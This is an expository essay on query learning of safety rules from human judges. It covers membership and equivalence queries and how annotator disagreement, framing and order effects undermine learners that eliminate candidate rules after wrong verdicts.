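# Learning what is forbidden from human judges who answer inconsistently

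## How a learner finds out what is forbidden by asking

Query learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, works out an unknown rule by asking questions of someone who can apply it. The theory took its standard form in the 1980s, in work on strings of symbols and simple abstract machines. Researchers now use it and related methods to learn what counts as unacceptable behaviour for a robot, a taxpayer or an AI agent. In these applications, a human judge, whom researchers call an "oracle" or "teacher", answers the questions.

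A learner can ask a judge about individual cases instead of having the judge write the rule down, which helps because people can often recognise a violation they could not have written down as a rule. Fratrič, Mohajeri Parizi and colleagues (2023), in *Do agents dream of abiding by the rules?*, start from tax law, where the line between planning and avoidance is unclear and depends on how authorities rule in individual cases. They propose showing sequences of transactions to a legal expert, who rules on each one, and inferring a norm from the rulings. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, describe a delivery robot's owner who knows how the robot should behave but cannot write temporal logic, the notation engineers use for requirements about the order of events.

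Gallego (2026) argues in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* that questions are useful because someone can give correct verdicts without being able to write down the rule. Flagging a dangerous step and writing a specification are different kinds of task. The first takes a yes or a no, while the second requires getting causes and priorities right and telling the agent what to do instead. In his example, a grid puzzle, pushing a box into a corner does permanent damage, and a reviewer can flag the push without being able to explain that the danger depends on the direction it came from. This argument seems right, but Gallego's experiments don't test it on people, since a program computed the warnings from a hidden score.

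*AutoSpec* (2026) refines safety rules for agents built on language models, using 191 records of agents running Python code. Its developers labelled each record as a whole, by hand, as safe or unsafe before the learning began. A query learner instead chooses what to show the judge next. This can save the judge a great deal of time, but it also makes the learner depend heavily on each answer.

### Three rules for one assistant

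A trace is a finite sequence of actions or events that one can show to a judge. A rule, or specification, is a function that marks every trace as permitted or forbidden, and a verdict is a judge's answer about whether one trace is permitted or forbidden. Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L∗ Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, point out that engineers often class a system's behaviours as safe or unsafe, and that a sequence of events identifies each behaviour. The unsafe behaviours therefore form a set of strings, which formal language theory calls a language, so methods for learning languages can also be used to learn prohibitions.

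Take an assistant that can do only two things: get a confirmation from its user, written c, or delete a file, written d. The trace cdd is one confirmation followed by two deletions. Here are three rules someone might have in mind for it:

- Rule A: each deletion must come directly after a confirmation.
- Rule B: one confirmation covers all later deletions.
- Rule C: never delete.

| Trace | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
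|---|---|---|---|
| c | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| d | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| cd | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| cdd | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |
| cdcd | permitted | permitted | forbidden |

All three rules forbid d, a deletion nobody confirmed. Only C forbids cd. A and C forbid cdd, while B permits it, and this is the only trace of three or fewer events that separates A from B. Reasonable judges may also disagree about cdd, since one person hears "yes, delete it" as permission to delete a single file and another as permission for the whole clean-up.

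A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a machine with finitely many states that reads a trace one event at a time and ends in a permitted or a forbidden state. Rule C needs two states, "nothing deleted" and "violated", and its machine never leaves "violated". Rules A and B each need three states, "no confirmation in force", "confirmation in force" and "violated". In both machines, a confirmation leads from "no confirmation in force" to "confirmation in force", and a deletion with no confirmation in force leads to "violated". The two machines differ in one transition. When a deletion happens with a confirmation in force, A's machine goes back to "no confirmation in force" and B's machine stays in "confirmation in force".

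Some rules can't be expressed as a finite-state machine. For example, checking "never more deletions than confirmations so far" requires counting without limit, which a finite number of states can't do.

### The questions

A membership query is the question "is this trace forbidden?" The answer is a single bit, which the learner uses to eliminate candidate rules. The version space is the set of candidates that agree with every answer so far. If the only candidates are A, B and C, asking about d eliminates none of them, because all three give the same verdict. Asking about cd is better. If the judge forbids it, only C remains. If the judge permits it, A and B remain, and asking about cdd determines which of them is the rule.

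The same idea works at a much larger scale. Roy and Huang's learner keeps a list of formulas consistent with the verdicts so far, picks two that are not equivalent, computes a trace on which they disagree and asks for a verdict on it. Either verdict rules out at least one of the two formulas. In their robot example, the target is that each pickup must be followed by a delivery before the next pickup, and the deciding trace is pickup, pickup, deliver. For the largest targets tested, the program generated up to 5.1 million candidate formulas. A run needed about 21 verdicts on average, ten of them on traces chosen at random before the comparisons began.

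Infinitely many rules that automata can express agree with any finite set of membership answers, as lecture notes from the University of Warsaw point out. Suppose a rule is the same as rule A, except that everything becomes permitted after the thousandth confirmation. No verdict on a trace of ordinary length will distinguish it from A. Roy and Huang avoid this problem by capping the length of the formulas, and their experiments assume that the learner knows the length of the right formula to within one symbol. Without a cap like this, the learner needs a different kind of question.

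In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a rule and asks the judge whether it is exactly right and, if not, on which trace it is wrong. A trace on which the proposed rule and the judge's rule differ is called a counterexample. If the learner proposes A to a judge who holds B, the judge should say no and give cdd, cdcdd, or any other trace that A forbids and B permits. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gives the standard definitions. Under them, the choice of counterexample is arbitrary, so a method counts as successful only if it works whichever counterexample the judge gives.

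A completeness query is the question "does this list of prohibitions leave anything out?" It corresponds exactly to the superset query in Angluin's paper. If $F$ is the set of traces that the list forbids and $F^*$ is the set that are really forbidden, the learner is asking whether $F \supseteq F^*$. If the answer is no, the judge supplies a forbidden trace that the list missed. The query does not test whether the list forbids too much. If the learner proposes rule C to a judge who holds A, the correct answer is that nothing is missing, even though C also forbids cd, which the judge allows.

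One completeness query can sometimes replace an enormous number of the other questions. Suppose exactly one sequence of $n$ events is forbidden and the learner doesn't know which. Angluin shows that a learner restricted to membership queries, equivalence queries and two further types may need $2^n - 1$ questions, because each answer may rule out only a single sequence. For sequences of twenty events, that is over a million questions. With a completeness query, the learner can propose any single prohibition, and if it's the wrong one, the counterexample has to be the forbidden sequence. This relies on a judge who can come up with the missing case on demand.

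### What a minimally adequate teacher buys

De la Higuera (2010), in *Learning with queries*, defines a minimally adequate teacher as an oracle that can answer membership queries and equivalence queries. The notion comes from Angluin (1987), whose *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* showed that her algorithm, L*, can use such a teacher to learn any rule that a finite automaton can express.

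The learner is guaranteed to stop and name a rule that gives the right verdict on every trace, including the infinitely many that nobody has looked at. This is called exact identification. The number of queries is also guaranteed to be polynomial in the number of states of the smallest automaton for the rule and in the length of the longest counterexample. The University of Oxford's lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* prove explicit bounds. With $m$ states, $k$ kinds of event and counterexamples of length at most $n$, the learner asks at most $m$ equivalence queries and about $m^2(1+k) + m \log_2 n$ membership queries. For rule A, which has three states, two kinds of event and counterexamples of up to eight events, the bounds are three equivalence queries and about 36 membership queries.

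The learner can be this certain after so few questions only because the teacher answers equivalence queries correctly. To do that, a person has to check the whole of a proposed rule for any departure from their own standard. Angluin wrote in 1988 that it may be unreasonable to expect correct answers of that kind from a domain expert. She instead drew traces at random and asked for verdicts on those, which weakens the guarantee to "probably, approximately right". Roy and Huang drop equivalence queries for the same reason. Both changes make the learner rely more on verdicts on single traces, which a person can at least give, so it matters a lot what those verdicts depend on.

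### What a real verdict depends on

A verdict from a person is a function of more than the trace:

$$v = f(x, j, t, w, h)$$

Here $x$ is the trace, $j$ the judge, $t$ the time, $w$ the wording of the question and $h$ the history of questions the judge has already answered. Query learning replaces all this with

$$v = r^*(x)$$

where $r^*$ is the target rule, the single fixed rule that the judge supposedly has in mind. Four of the five arguments have disappeared. Theories that allow for chance make much the same move. Huang, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany*, describe the usual oracle of active learning (the wider field in which a program chooses which examples a person should label) as one that draws its answer $y$ from a distribution $p(y \mid x)$. Such an answer can be random, but its odds still depend on $x$ alone.

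The simplification bundles together four assumptions, and people break each of them in a different way.

1. There is one target rule. Every judge applies the same $r^*$ from the first question to the last, and $r^*$ is among the rules the learner is able to consider. Two colleagues who hold A and B break this assumption as soon as the learner shows them cdd, and neither of them has been careless. Fratrič and colleagues adopt the assumption openly: they expect a norm to emerge from experts' decisions "assuming consistency in the rulings".
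2. Every answer is correct. People misread traces and press the wrong key. They also respond to framing, meaning wording, order or context that changes a verdict although the trace is the same. Describe cdd as "the user approved the clean-up and the assistant removed two files", then as "the assistant removed a second file without asking again", and the same person might well permit it once and forbid it once.
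3. Every question gets an answer. Real judges sometimes say "unsure", which is an abstention. In an example from Huang and colleagues, someone is sorting web pages into basketball and everything else, gets through the easy ones quickly, and then meets a page about basketball jerseys and cannot decide.
4. Asking leaves the standard as it was. Someone who never thought about repeated deletions before seeing cdd may settle the matter on the spot and stick to it from then on. Another judge, warmed up on a string of harmless traces, might have settled it the other way. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which both the content and the order of earlier questions influenced people's answers.

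*Proactive learning* (Donmez and Carbonell, 2008) gives an earlier list of this kind. It criticizes active learning for assuming an oracle that is infallible, indefatigable (always willing to answer), individual (the only one) and insensitive to costs (always free or always the same price). A single oracle gives the learner one target rule only if that person is consistent. Price affects how many questions the learner can ask, but not which answers are right. The list doesn't cover a standard that changes because of the questions, which is arguably the hardest of these problems for the learner to detect.

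Researchers who study learning safety rules have recently mostly kept the four assumptions in their experiments, and they usually acknowledge this. Gallego calls his source of warnings idealised because, apart from deliberately added noise, it matches the hidden standard perfectly and responds at once. Roy and Huang's teacher is a program that evaluates the target formula, and they leave human users and noisy labels to future work. When their learner compared every remaining rival, it found a formula equivalent to the right one in all 180 runs. This is good evidence that the search procedure works when the four assumptions hold, but very little evidence of how it would perform with a human teacher.

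### Kinds of error

Suppose the target is rule A, so the right verdict on cdd is "forbidden", but a judge says "permitted". How a learner can respond depends on the kind of mistake the judge made.

An independent error is a wrong answer that may change to the right one if the learner asks again. For example, a judge whose attention lapsed may allow cdd the first time and forbid it the second. Gallego's added noise is of this type, since each harmless step independently triggers a false warning with probability $p$. At $p = 0.5$, the average safety score across five small grid environments fell by only 15%, though in the worst of them it fell by 59%. The language model in his system had some success at distinguishing real warnings from false ones by whether they recurred. Under one set of rules it wrote, an action counted as dangerous only if the same warning had appeared in at least two episodes.

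A persistent error is a wrong answer that the judge repeats each time the learner asks the same question, perhaps because she misunderstood the policy when she started the job. If the learner asks her about cdd ten times, it gets the same wrong answer ten times, and if it treats agreement as a sign of reliability, it will grow more confident for no reason. Always asking a question in the same slanted wording can have the same effect. In the technical literature, "random noise" may mean either persistent errors or errors that vary when the question is repeated. Ye and colleagues flip verdicts at random, but according to the 2022 conference version of their paper, the noisy device gives the same answer whenever the same question comes up again, so its randomly placed errors are persistent.

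Structured errors follow a pattern across traces, such as missing every violation of one kind. A judge who checks only the first deletion for a confirmation will get cdd, cddd and cdcdd wrong. An error can be both persistent and structured, since persistence concerns repeated questions about one trace and structure concerns many traces. Structure seems to do more harm. Ye and colleagues ran a relative of Angluin's algorithm on several hundred random automata, with different kinds of noise in the answers. When the noise was random, the learned automaton was very often closer to the original than the noisy answers were. When the noise came from a second machine that kept a running count, the learner treated the pattern in the errors as part of the rule, and the learned automaton ended up closer to the noisy answers instead.

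Drift is a change over time in the standard behind a judge's verdicts. Fratrič and colleagues mention the "Double Irish–Dutch Sandwich", a scheme for routing royalty payments through tax havens that was legal until 2015. An expert who judged the same chain of payments in 2014 and again in 2016 should give two different verdicts, and both would be correct. A learner that ignores dates can't distinguish this from a mistake in one of the two years. A learner can tell drift from error only by asking the same question many times, because independent errors scatter through the record, while drift tends to produce a run of one verdict followed by a run of the other.

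Calling a verdict an error presupposes a target rule that it fails to match. The judge who holds rule A but checks only the first deletion forbids d and permits cd and cdd. Her verdict on every trace matches that of a careful colleague who sincerely holds rule B, so no number of membership queries can distinguish them. Calling her verdicts structured error rather than a correct report of rule B requires information beyond the verdicts, such as her changing her mind once someone points out the second deletion. Even then, it isn't obvious that she held rule A all along. The problem is worse with several judges. Yan, Fung and colleagues warn in *Active Learning from Multiple Knowledge Sources* that "ground-truth may not exist" when a learner draws on many annotators. If half a team holds A and the other half holds B, one can still count how often each person departs from the majority, but that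 number measures disagreement and doesn't show that anybody got cdd wrong.

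## How much verdicts vary between judges, over time and with wording

How much this matters depends on how often judges disagree with each other, change their answers over time or respond to differences in wording. Most measurements come from people labelling harmful posts, rating chatbot replies or judging hypothetical life-and-death dilemmas. Hardly any involve a trace like cdd, so the numbers apply only roughly to query learning.

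### Between judges

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) covers annotators who sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral. Their agreement came to 0.50 on *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026)'s chosen measure, Fleiss' kappa, which removes the agreement one would expect from luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of pairs of labels that match, and $P_e$ is the share that would match if the annotators had assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so these annotators' agreement was halfway between the two. They agreed more on whether a hateful tweet was violent, averaging 0.67 on a related statistic, with a range of 0.45 to 0.79 across languages.

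Raw agreement can look much better than this. When the annotators marked tweets as scams, they agreed more than 97% of the time, but kappa averaged only 0.25. With those two values, the formula gives a $P_e$ of about 96%. Almost every tweet is obviously not a scam, so random labels in the same proportions would match that often, and the annotators gained only about one of the remaining four percentage points. So even when judges agree on 97% of traces, we may learn very little about how well they agree on the few that are open to dispute.

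When three annotators label each tweet, a two-to-one split could reflect a mistake or a real difference in standards. *DICES Dataset* (2023) was an early attempt to collect enough verdicts to distinguish the two. In its smaller part, 123 people rated the safety of each of 350 conversations with a chatbot. Its developers excluded 19 raters, leaving 104 per conversation. Trust and safety experts also rated the same conversations and gave their reasons.

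With that many raters, one can also check whether disagreement follows group lines. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) uses data of this kind to separate the polarization that annotator groups can account for from the rest. A gap between groups may explain much less of the disagreement than it seems to. Suppose 60% of one group forbid cdd and 40% of another, equally large group do. The variance of a yes-or-no verdict is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for everyone together and 0.24 inside each group. Group membership accounts for the remaining 0.01, or 4% of the variance. Even if the split were 80% against 20%, it would account for only 36%, so a learner that knew every judge's group would still face most of the disagreement.

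### The same judge, asked again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients switched left to right and the features reordered to make the repeats harder to notice. Of 82 recruits, 52 answered enough questions to be included.

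Boerstler and colleagues defined stability as the share of times a person made whichever choice they made more often, so it can't fall below 50%. On three pairs of patients where nearly everyone made the same choice, stability averaged over 99%. On three pairs that divided the participants, it averaged 86% to 88%, and individuals ranged from 50% to 100%. Only five people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. If each answer is treated as an independent draw, these averages and spreads imply that a person asked the same question twice would contradict themselves about 20% of the time on the divisive pairs and 1% to 2% of the time on the others.

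People seem to have wavered because the choices were close, rather than because they were careless. On the divisive pairs, they took longer when they answered against their usual choice (on one pair, 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1). Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, and found that people wavered more when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores (the rank correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.54).

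A person might answer single questions inconsistently but still have a stable overall standard, so the researchers fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. With one type of model, two sessions from the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, and two different people agreed on 73%. An artificial participant who always followed a fixed rule reached only 89%, so perhaps half of the apparent inconsistency within a person comes from the difficulty of fitting a model to so few answers. The remaining inconsistency is still large compared with the difference between people.

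People also waver when they judge right and wrong, which is closer to forbidding something than choosing between two patients is. Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier research on sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone must cause one death to prevent several. Depending on the dilemma, 8% to 20% of participants reversed their answer about whether the person should act. Those who changed sides between the first and second weeks were more likely than others to change again in the third, and few of the changes came from people who said that thought or discussion had changed their minds. This is some evidence that the people who changed sides were undecided, since people whose standard had drifted would mostly have kept their new answers.

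Ratings of AI output vary in a similar way. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched PRISM, a collection of people's scores for language model replies, for cases where one person had scored nearly the same exchange twice. They found 683 such pairs, and in 136 of them (20%) the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

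Ghafouri and colleagues then looked at 44 cases in which a person had given the same exchange two scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", answers from people with no real opinion to report, and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. Because they selected these cases for being inconsistent, the proportions don't show how common either kind is among ratings in general. The distinction is still useful, because averaging two inconsistent scores can mix two reasonable standards. For example, someone who gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 points and later 54 may have been crediting its balance the first time and faulting its evasiveness the second.

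### Wording and order

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording using PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. The researchers identified three pairs of requests they considered equivalent in meaning and compared each rater's scores within a pair. Of 281 comparisons, 71% stayed within 15 points and 17% differed by more than 30. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. It's hard to see what difference between those requests would justify that gap, though a rater might dispute that they are exactly equivalent.

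Verdicts depend on the wording of the question as well as the wording of the case. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, gave online participants 15 short stories and asked about the acts using one of four adjectives. Participants were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". A learner trained on answers to "is this trace forbidden?" may therefore learn a more permissive rule than one trained on answers to "is this trace wrong?", even if the judge answers each question consistently.

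Showing two cases together can reverse how people rank them. Across six studies with 719 participants, *Moral preference reversals* compared directly killing one person to save many with indirectly killing one person to save a few. People who rated the cases separately thought the direct killing was worse, while people who saw them side by side thought the indirect killing was worse. A system that learns from separate verdicts and one that learns from comparisons could thus infer conflicting standards from the same judge.

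Psychologists have studied valence framing most, where the same outcomes are described as either gains or losses. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, a disease threatens 600 people. When participants were told that one programme would save 200 of them for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble. When participants were told instead that 400 would die under the same programme, 22% preferred it. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. In experiments where different people saw different frames, the average effect was $d = 0.50$, so the frames moved the average answer by half a standard deviation.

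That figure is probably too high. Small studies with small effects were missing from the published record, and suspiciously many results sat right at the threshold for statistical significance. Correcting for the missing studies lowered the estimate to $d = 0.22$. If opinion is evenly divided and leanings follow a bell curve, $d = 0.50$ corresponds to about 60% forbidding an act under one frame and 40% under the other, and $d = 0.22$ to about 54% and 46%. More than four-fifths of the effect sizes came from the disease problem or variations on it, so they are weaker evidence about how someone would judge the deletion of a file.

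Order effects are closer to a learner's situation, because a learner has to ask its questions in some order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) compared philosophers with other people, and *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2016) tabulates their results. In one dilemma about a vest, participants judged whether a harmful act was morally equivalent to a harmful omission. They also said whether they accepted the general principle that killing one person as a means of saving several is worse than killing one as a side effect.

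| Group | Act and omission equivalent: act first / omission first | Accept the principle: side-effect cases first / means cases first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 44% / 33% | 46% / 53% |
| Academics outside philosophy | 42% / 23% | 51% / 55% (not significant) |
| Philosophers | 38% / 25% | 62% / 46% |
| Holders of ethics doctorates | 38% / 17% | 59% / 40% (not significant) |

Expertise didn't obviously protect against order effects. The order of the cases moved ethicists' verdicts on the vest dilemma by 21 points, more than any other group's. Among philosophers, it also moved acceptance of the principle by 16 points. So a learner can't avoid order effects just by hiring an expert, or by asking the expert about rules after a series of cases.

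### Do most verdicts survive?

Demaree-Cotton doesn't think results like these show that moral judgments are unreliable. She argues that reliability depends on how likely a person is to have judged differently under the other frame, which she estimates from the gap between the two groups. In an experiment by Haidt and Baron, people judged a man who lies about a defect in the car he is selling. When the buyer was first a stranger and later a friend, 88% thought that lying to the friend was worse. With the order reversed, 66% did. The gap is 22 points, so she concludes that 78% of judgments would have stayed the same. The average across the studies she collected is about 80%, even though she counts only those that found a statistically significant effect.

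McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between two groups does not give the chance that a given person's judgment depends on the frame. The difference is a net figure. If some people move from yes to no and others move from no to yes, they cancel out in the totals. With $p_A$ and $p_B$ as the shares saying yes under the two frames, the share of people who would change their answer can be anywhere in the range

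$$|p_A - p_B| \;\le\; \text{share who change} \;\le\; \min(p_A + p_B,\; 2 - p_A - p_B)$$

The share of people whose verdict changed is between 22% and 46% for the car, and between 21% and 55% for the ethicists and the vest. Demaree-Cotton uses the lower figure each time, which is right only if nobody moves against the general trend. Her 80% is better read as the largest share of verdicts that could have stayed the same in those studies.

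Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that the way to settle the extent of framing effects is to show the same people both frames. This helps, but a noticeable minority change their answers to dilemmas from one week to the next even when the frame stays the same, so some of the people who switch in such a study would have switched anyway. The study therefore also needs a measure of how often people switch when they see the same frame twice.

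The two sides differ less about the size of the effect than they seem to. A gap of 20 points is about what $d = 0.50$ implies for an evenly divided question, and the corrected figure implies less than half of that. They disagree mainly about what follows from the effect. Demaree-Cotton asks whether a person is justified in trusting a moral intuition without further argument, and 80% may well be good enough for that, but not for a learner that permanently discards a candidate rule after one verdict.

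She also leaves open whether wording sways everyone a fifth of the time or sways a fifth of people all the time. The difference matters a great deal to a learner with only one judge. In the first case, the learner gets occasional bad answers. In the second, it has a one-in-five chance of having a judge whose answers to every question of that kind depend on the wording.

I think her strongest point is that the experiments mostly use strange dilemmas, about which people have weak attitudes.

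People's answers to the footbridge dilemma, in which someone pushes a man in front of a trolley to save five others, barely changed with the order of presentation (76% against 80% in one study). She expects answers to be even more stable on everyday questions about which people hold firm views. That seems likely, and would be reassuring if a learner asked mostly such questions.

### What asking again would average out

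Think of a judge as having a leaning towards "forbidden" on trace $x$, made up of several parts:

$$s = \mu_x + b_{jx} + f_{wx} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu_x$ is the average leaning of all judges, $b_{jx}$ is how far judge $j$ departs from it, $f_{wx}$ is the effect of the wording $w$, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever happens to be different on that occasion. If the learner asks the same judge $n$ times in the same words and averages the results, the variance is

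$$\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_f^2 + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{n}$$

Repeating a question shrinks only the last part. Most of the wavering in the kidney study belongs to that part, so it behaves much like independent error, and repeated questions would usually recover a person's more common answer. They would not help with participants whose stability was near 50%, because those participants had no more common answer. The repetition also has to be disguised, as it was in that study, because a judge who remembers her last answer may give it again, which turns an independent error into a persistent one.

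Framing effects are persistent errors as long as the wording stays fixed. If the learner varies the wording, $f_{wx}$ averages out to the extent that different wordings push verdicts in different directions. The learner can't average out the effect of question order this way for a single judge, because she can't judge a trace again as if she hadn't seen the earlier ones, but it can show other judges the traces in a different order.

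Repeating a question, however many times, doesn't remove the differences between judges. Asking more people gives a better estimate of $\mu_x$, but in a team split evenly between rules A and B, $\mu_x$ on cdd falls midway between the two rules' verdicts and matches neither.

In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more inconsistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the other half. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's classification for 18.6% of the requests. If inconsistent raters really are more permissive, collecting more ratings from the same mix of people would not remove this bias. But the scale could explain part of the pattern, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of the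 inconsistency, so a learner couldn't easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

### Learners ask about the hard cases

In the kidney study, people answered the clear cases much more consistently than the divisive ones, but a query learner gains little by asking about clear cases, since all its remaining candidates usually agree on them. When the candidates are rules that sensible people might hold, sensible people will disagree about the traces that separate those rules. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) describes a common method that explicitly targets such cases by fitting a boundary to the answers so far and then asking about the comparison closest to it.

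The first few questions may still be easy, because the early candidates include rules that no one would defend. The questions get harder as the learner rules out more candidates. Suppose the learner only still has to learn how many files the assistant may delete after each confirmation, and the limit could be any whole number from 0 to 63. Rule C sets it at zero and rule A at one. A learner that always asks about the middle of the remaining range needs six verdicts.

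Now suppose the judge is always right except on the eight cases nearest her limit, four on either side, where she is wrong one time in five. On random numbers of files from 1 to 64, she would typically be right 97.5% of the time. But after three questions only eight candidates remain, and the last three questions all fall among her eight difficult cases. The chance that she gets all three right is $0.8^3$, or about 51%, so the learner would reach the wrong limit about half the time. A test of her reliability therefore has to use the questions the learner will ask.

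Questions about close calls can be worth asking even if people answer them inconsistently. Keswani and colleagues simulated people whose answers varied most when the two options were nearly equal in value. A Bayesian learner that selected its questions and treated answers as evidence of varying strength still needed fewer questions than one that chose them at random. When the simulated person's whole standard varied from answer to answer, this advantage held only if the variation was small. When the standard changed drastically after the first few questions and each case had many features, selecting questions did no better than choosing them at random, and sometimes did worse, because the learner had based its later questions on answers that no longer applied.

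## What one wrong answer does to a learner that eliminates rules

The simplest query learner deletes every rule that an answer contradicts and never considers it again. It works in a loop:

1. List the candidate rules.
2. Pick two that differ.
3. Find a trace on which they differ and ask the judge about it.
4. Delete every rule that the verdict contradicts.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when no two remaining rules differ.

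If the candidate rules are A, B and C and the judge holds A, two correct answers lead the learner to A. She permits cd, which eliminates C, and forbids cdd, which eliminates B.

Suppose the judge misreads cd and forbids it. Rules A and B both permit cd, so the learner eliminates them. Only rule C, "never delete", remains, so the learner stops and returns it without asking about cdd. The judge may notice her mistake later, but no step in the loop restores an eliminated rule. If the learner asked about cd again and got the right verdict, it would eliminate C too and have no rules left.

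Later correct answers don't repair an early mistake. Suppose the assistant may delete at most 40 files after each confirmation, and the learner has to find this limit, knowing only that it is between 0 and 63. The learner first asks about deleting 32 files, and the judge wrongly forbids it, so the learner considers only limits below 32. It then asks about 16, 24, 28, 30 and 31 files, is correctly told that each is permitted, and settles on 31. Five "permitted" answers in a row suggest that something went wrong, because they would occur only one time in 32 if all the limits below 32 were equally likely. But the learner can't use this clue, since none of the five answers contradicts a limit of 31.

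### Where the guarantee needs correct answers

Roy and Huang run this loop on temporal-logic formulas. Their learner keeps one formula as its current hypothesis, starting with one of the shortest that fit the verdicts so far. It compares the hypothesis with an alternative by asking the judge about a trace that the two formulas classify differently. If the verdict contradicts the hypothesis, the alternative replaces it. If no such trace exists, the two formulas express the same rule, and the learner drops the alternative without asking the judge.

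The tests covered 36 target rules. For 20 of these, events could come in any order. The other 16 were set in small simulated worlds, such as an office floor or a taxi route, where only some sequences can happen. With a simulated teacher that made no errors, a run took an average of 16.2 membership queries in the first group and 12.5 in the second. The learner needs so few because one verdict can delete a large share of the list. For the largest targets, the list has up to 5.1 million formulas, and halving it 23 times is enough to leave a single rule. A wrong verdict can delete just as large a share, and it always deletes the target.

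Roy and Huang prove that the learner identifies the target under certain conditions. Let $N$ be the number of different rules on the list, counting equivalent formulas once. If the target is on the list and the learner compares its hypothesis with every rival, it asks at most $N - 1$ questions after its initial sample and ends with a formula equivalent to the target. The proof has two parts:

- Each question separates two rules that are still on the list, so either verdict deletes at least one of them. The learner therefore stops after at most $N - 1$ questions.
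- Every verdict comes from the target, so no verdict can contradict the target. The target therefore stays on the list, and when only one rule is left, it must be the target.

Only the second part assumes the answers are correct. If the judge makes a mistake, the learner still stops within $N - 1$ questions and returns a formula that agrees with every verdict it received, including the wrong one, so someone watching the run would see nothing unusual.

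The learner can also miss the target if it stops before comparing every rival. With all verdicts correct, a learner that checked only the three shortest rivals before stopping found the target in 92 of 100 runs in the first group and 40 of 80 in the simulated worlds.

### Wrong hints

Roy and Huang tested wrong hints, which are the closest thing in their experiments to wrong verdicts, which they didn't test. A hint is extra information about the rule that the teacher gives in answer to a question in ordinary language. The teacher may name a type of problem to look for, such as a missing event, or state a requirement, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery".

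The learner can use a hint to rank the candidates, first comparing those that fit it but keeping the rest. Or it can prune them, searching only those that fit the hint and widening the search only if none of them agree with the verdicts.

| Wrong hint | Runs that found the target, any order of events | Runs that found the target, simulated worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Type of problem, used for ranking | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 |
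| Type of problem, used for pruning | 74 of 100 | 43 of 80 |
| Stated requirement, used for pruning | 58 of 100 | not reported |

Without hints, the learner succeeded in all of these runs. Wrong hints used for ranking did no harm and changed the average number of questions by at most 3%. Wrong hints used for pruning cut the success rate to between 54% and 74%. Correct pruning hints reduced the number of questions by at most 16%, so pruning seems worth the risk only if hints are almost always right.

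The pruning failures happened because the search widens only when it runs out of candidates. If a wrong formula fits both the hint and all the verdicts, the learner never searches beyond the restricted list. Some of these failures may be minor, since Roy and Huang count a run as successful only if the formula is exactly equivalent to the target. In one example, the hint was wrong only about the empty trace, in which nothing happens, and so was the formula the learner returned.

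All the verdicts in this experiment were correct, so its success rates don't measure how the learner would do with a judge who makes mistakes. A wrong verdict should be worse than a wrong hint. The learner can recover from a wrong hint by widening its search, and often did. But it checks every formula against every verdict, however wide the search, so one wrong verdict always rules out the target.

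### How long the right rule survives

If each answer is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, the target survives $n$ answers with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

With a 5% error rate and 16 answers, the target's chance of surviving is $0.95^{16}$, or about 0.44. A judge who is right 95% of the time would therefore lead the learner to the wrong rule more often than to the right one. Roy and Huang's runs in the first group took between 10 and 32 questions. At the same error rate, the target would survive the shortest run 60% of the time and the longest 19%.

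A constant error rate is unrealistic, because the learner's chosen questions tend to be harder than random ones. In the kidney study, people departed from their usual answer less than 1% of the time on the clear pairs and about 13% of the time on the divisive ones. Suppose a judge has a 1% chance of error on each of the ten random traces that start a run and a 13% chance on each of six traces the learner chose. The target then survives with probability $0.99^{10} \times 0.87^6$, or about 0.39, and almost all the risk comes from the six chosen traces.

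### An empty list and a wrong survivor

After a wrong answer, the learner may be left with no rules or with a wrong rule. It can tell that something has gone wrong if no rules remain, but not if a wrong rule remains, because that rule agrees with every recorded answer.

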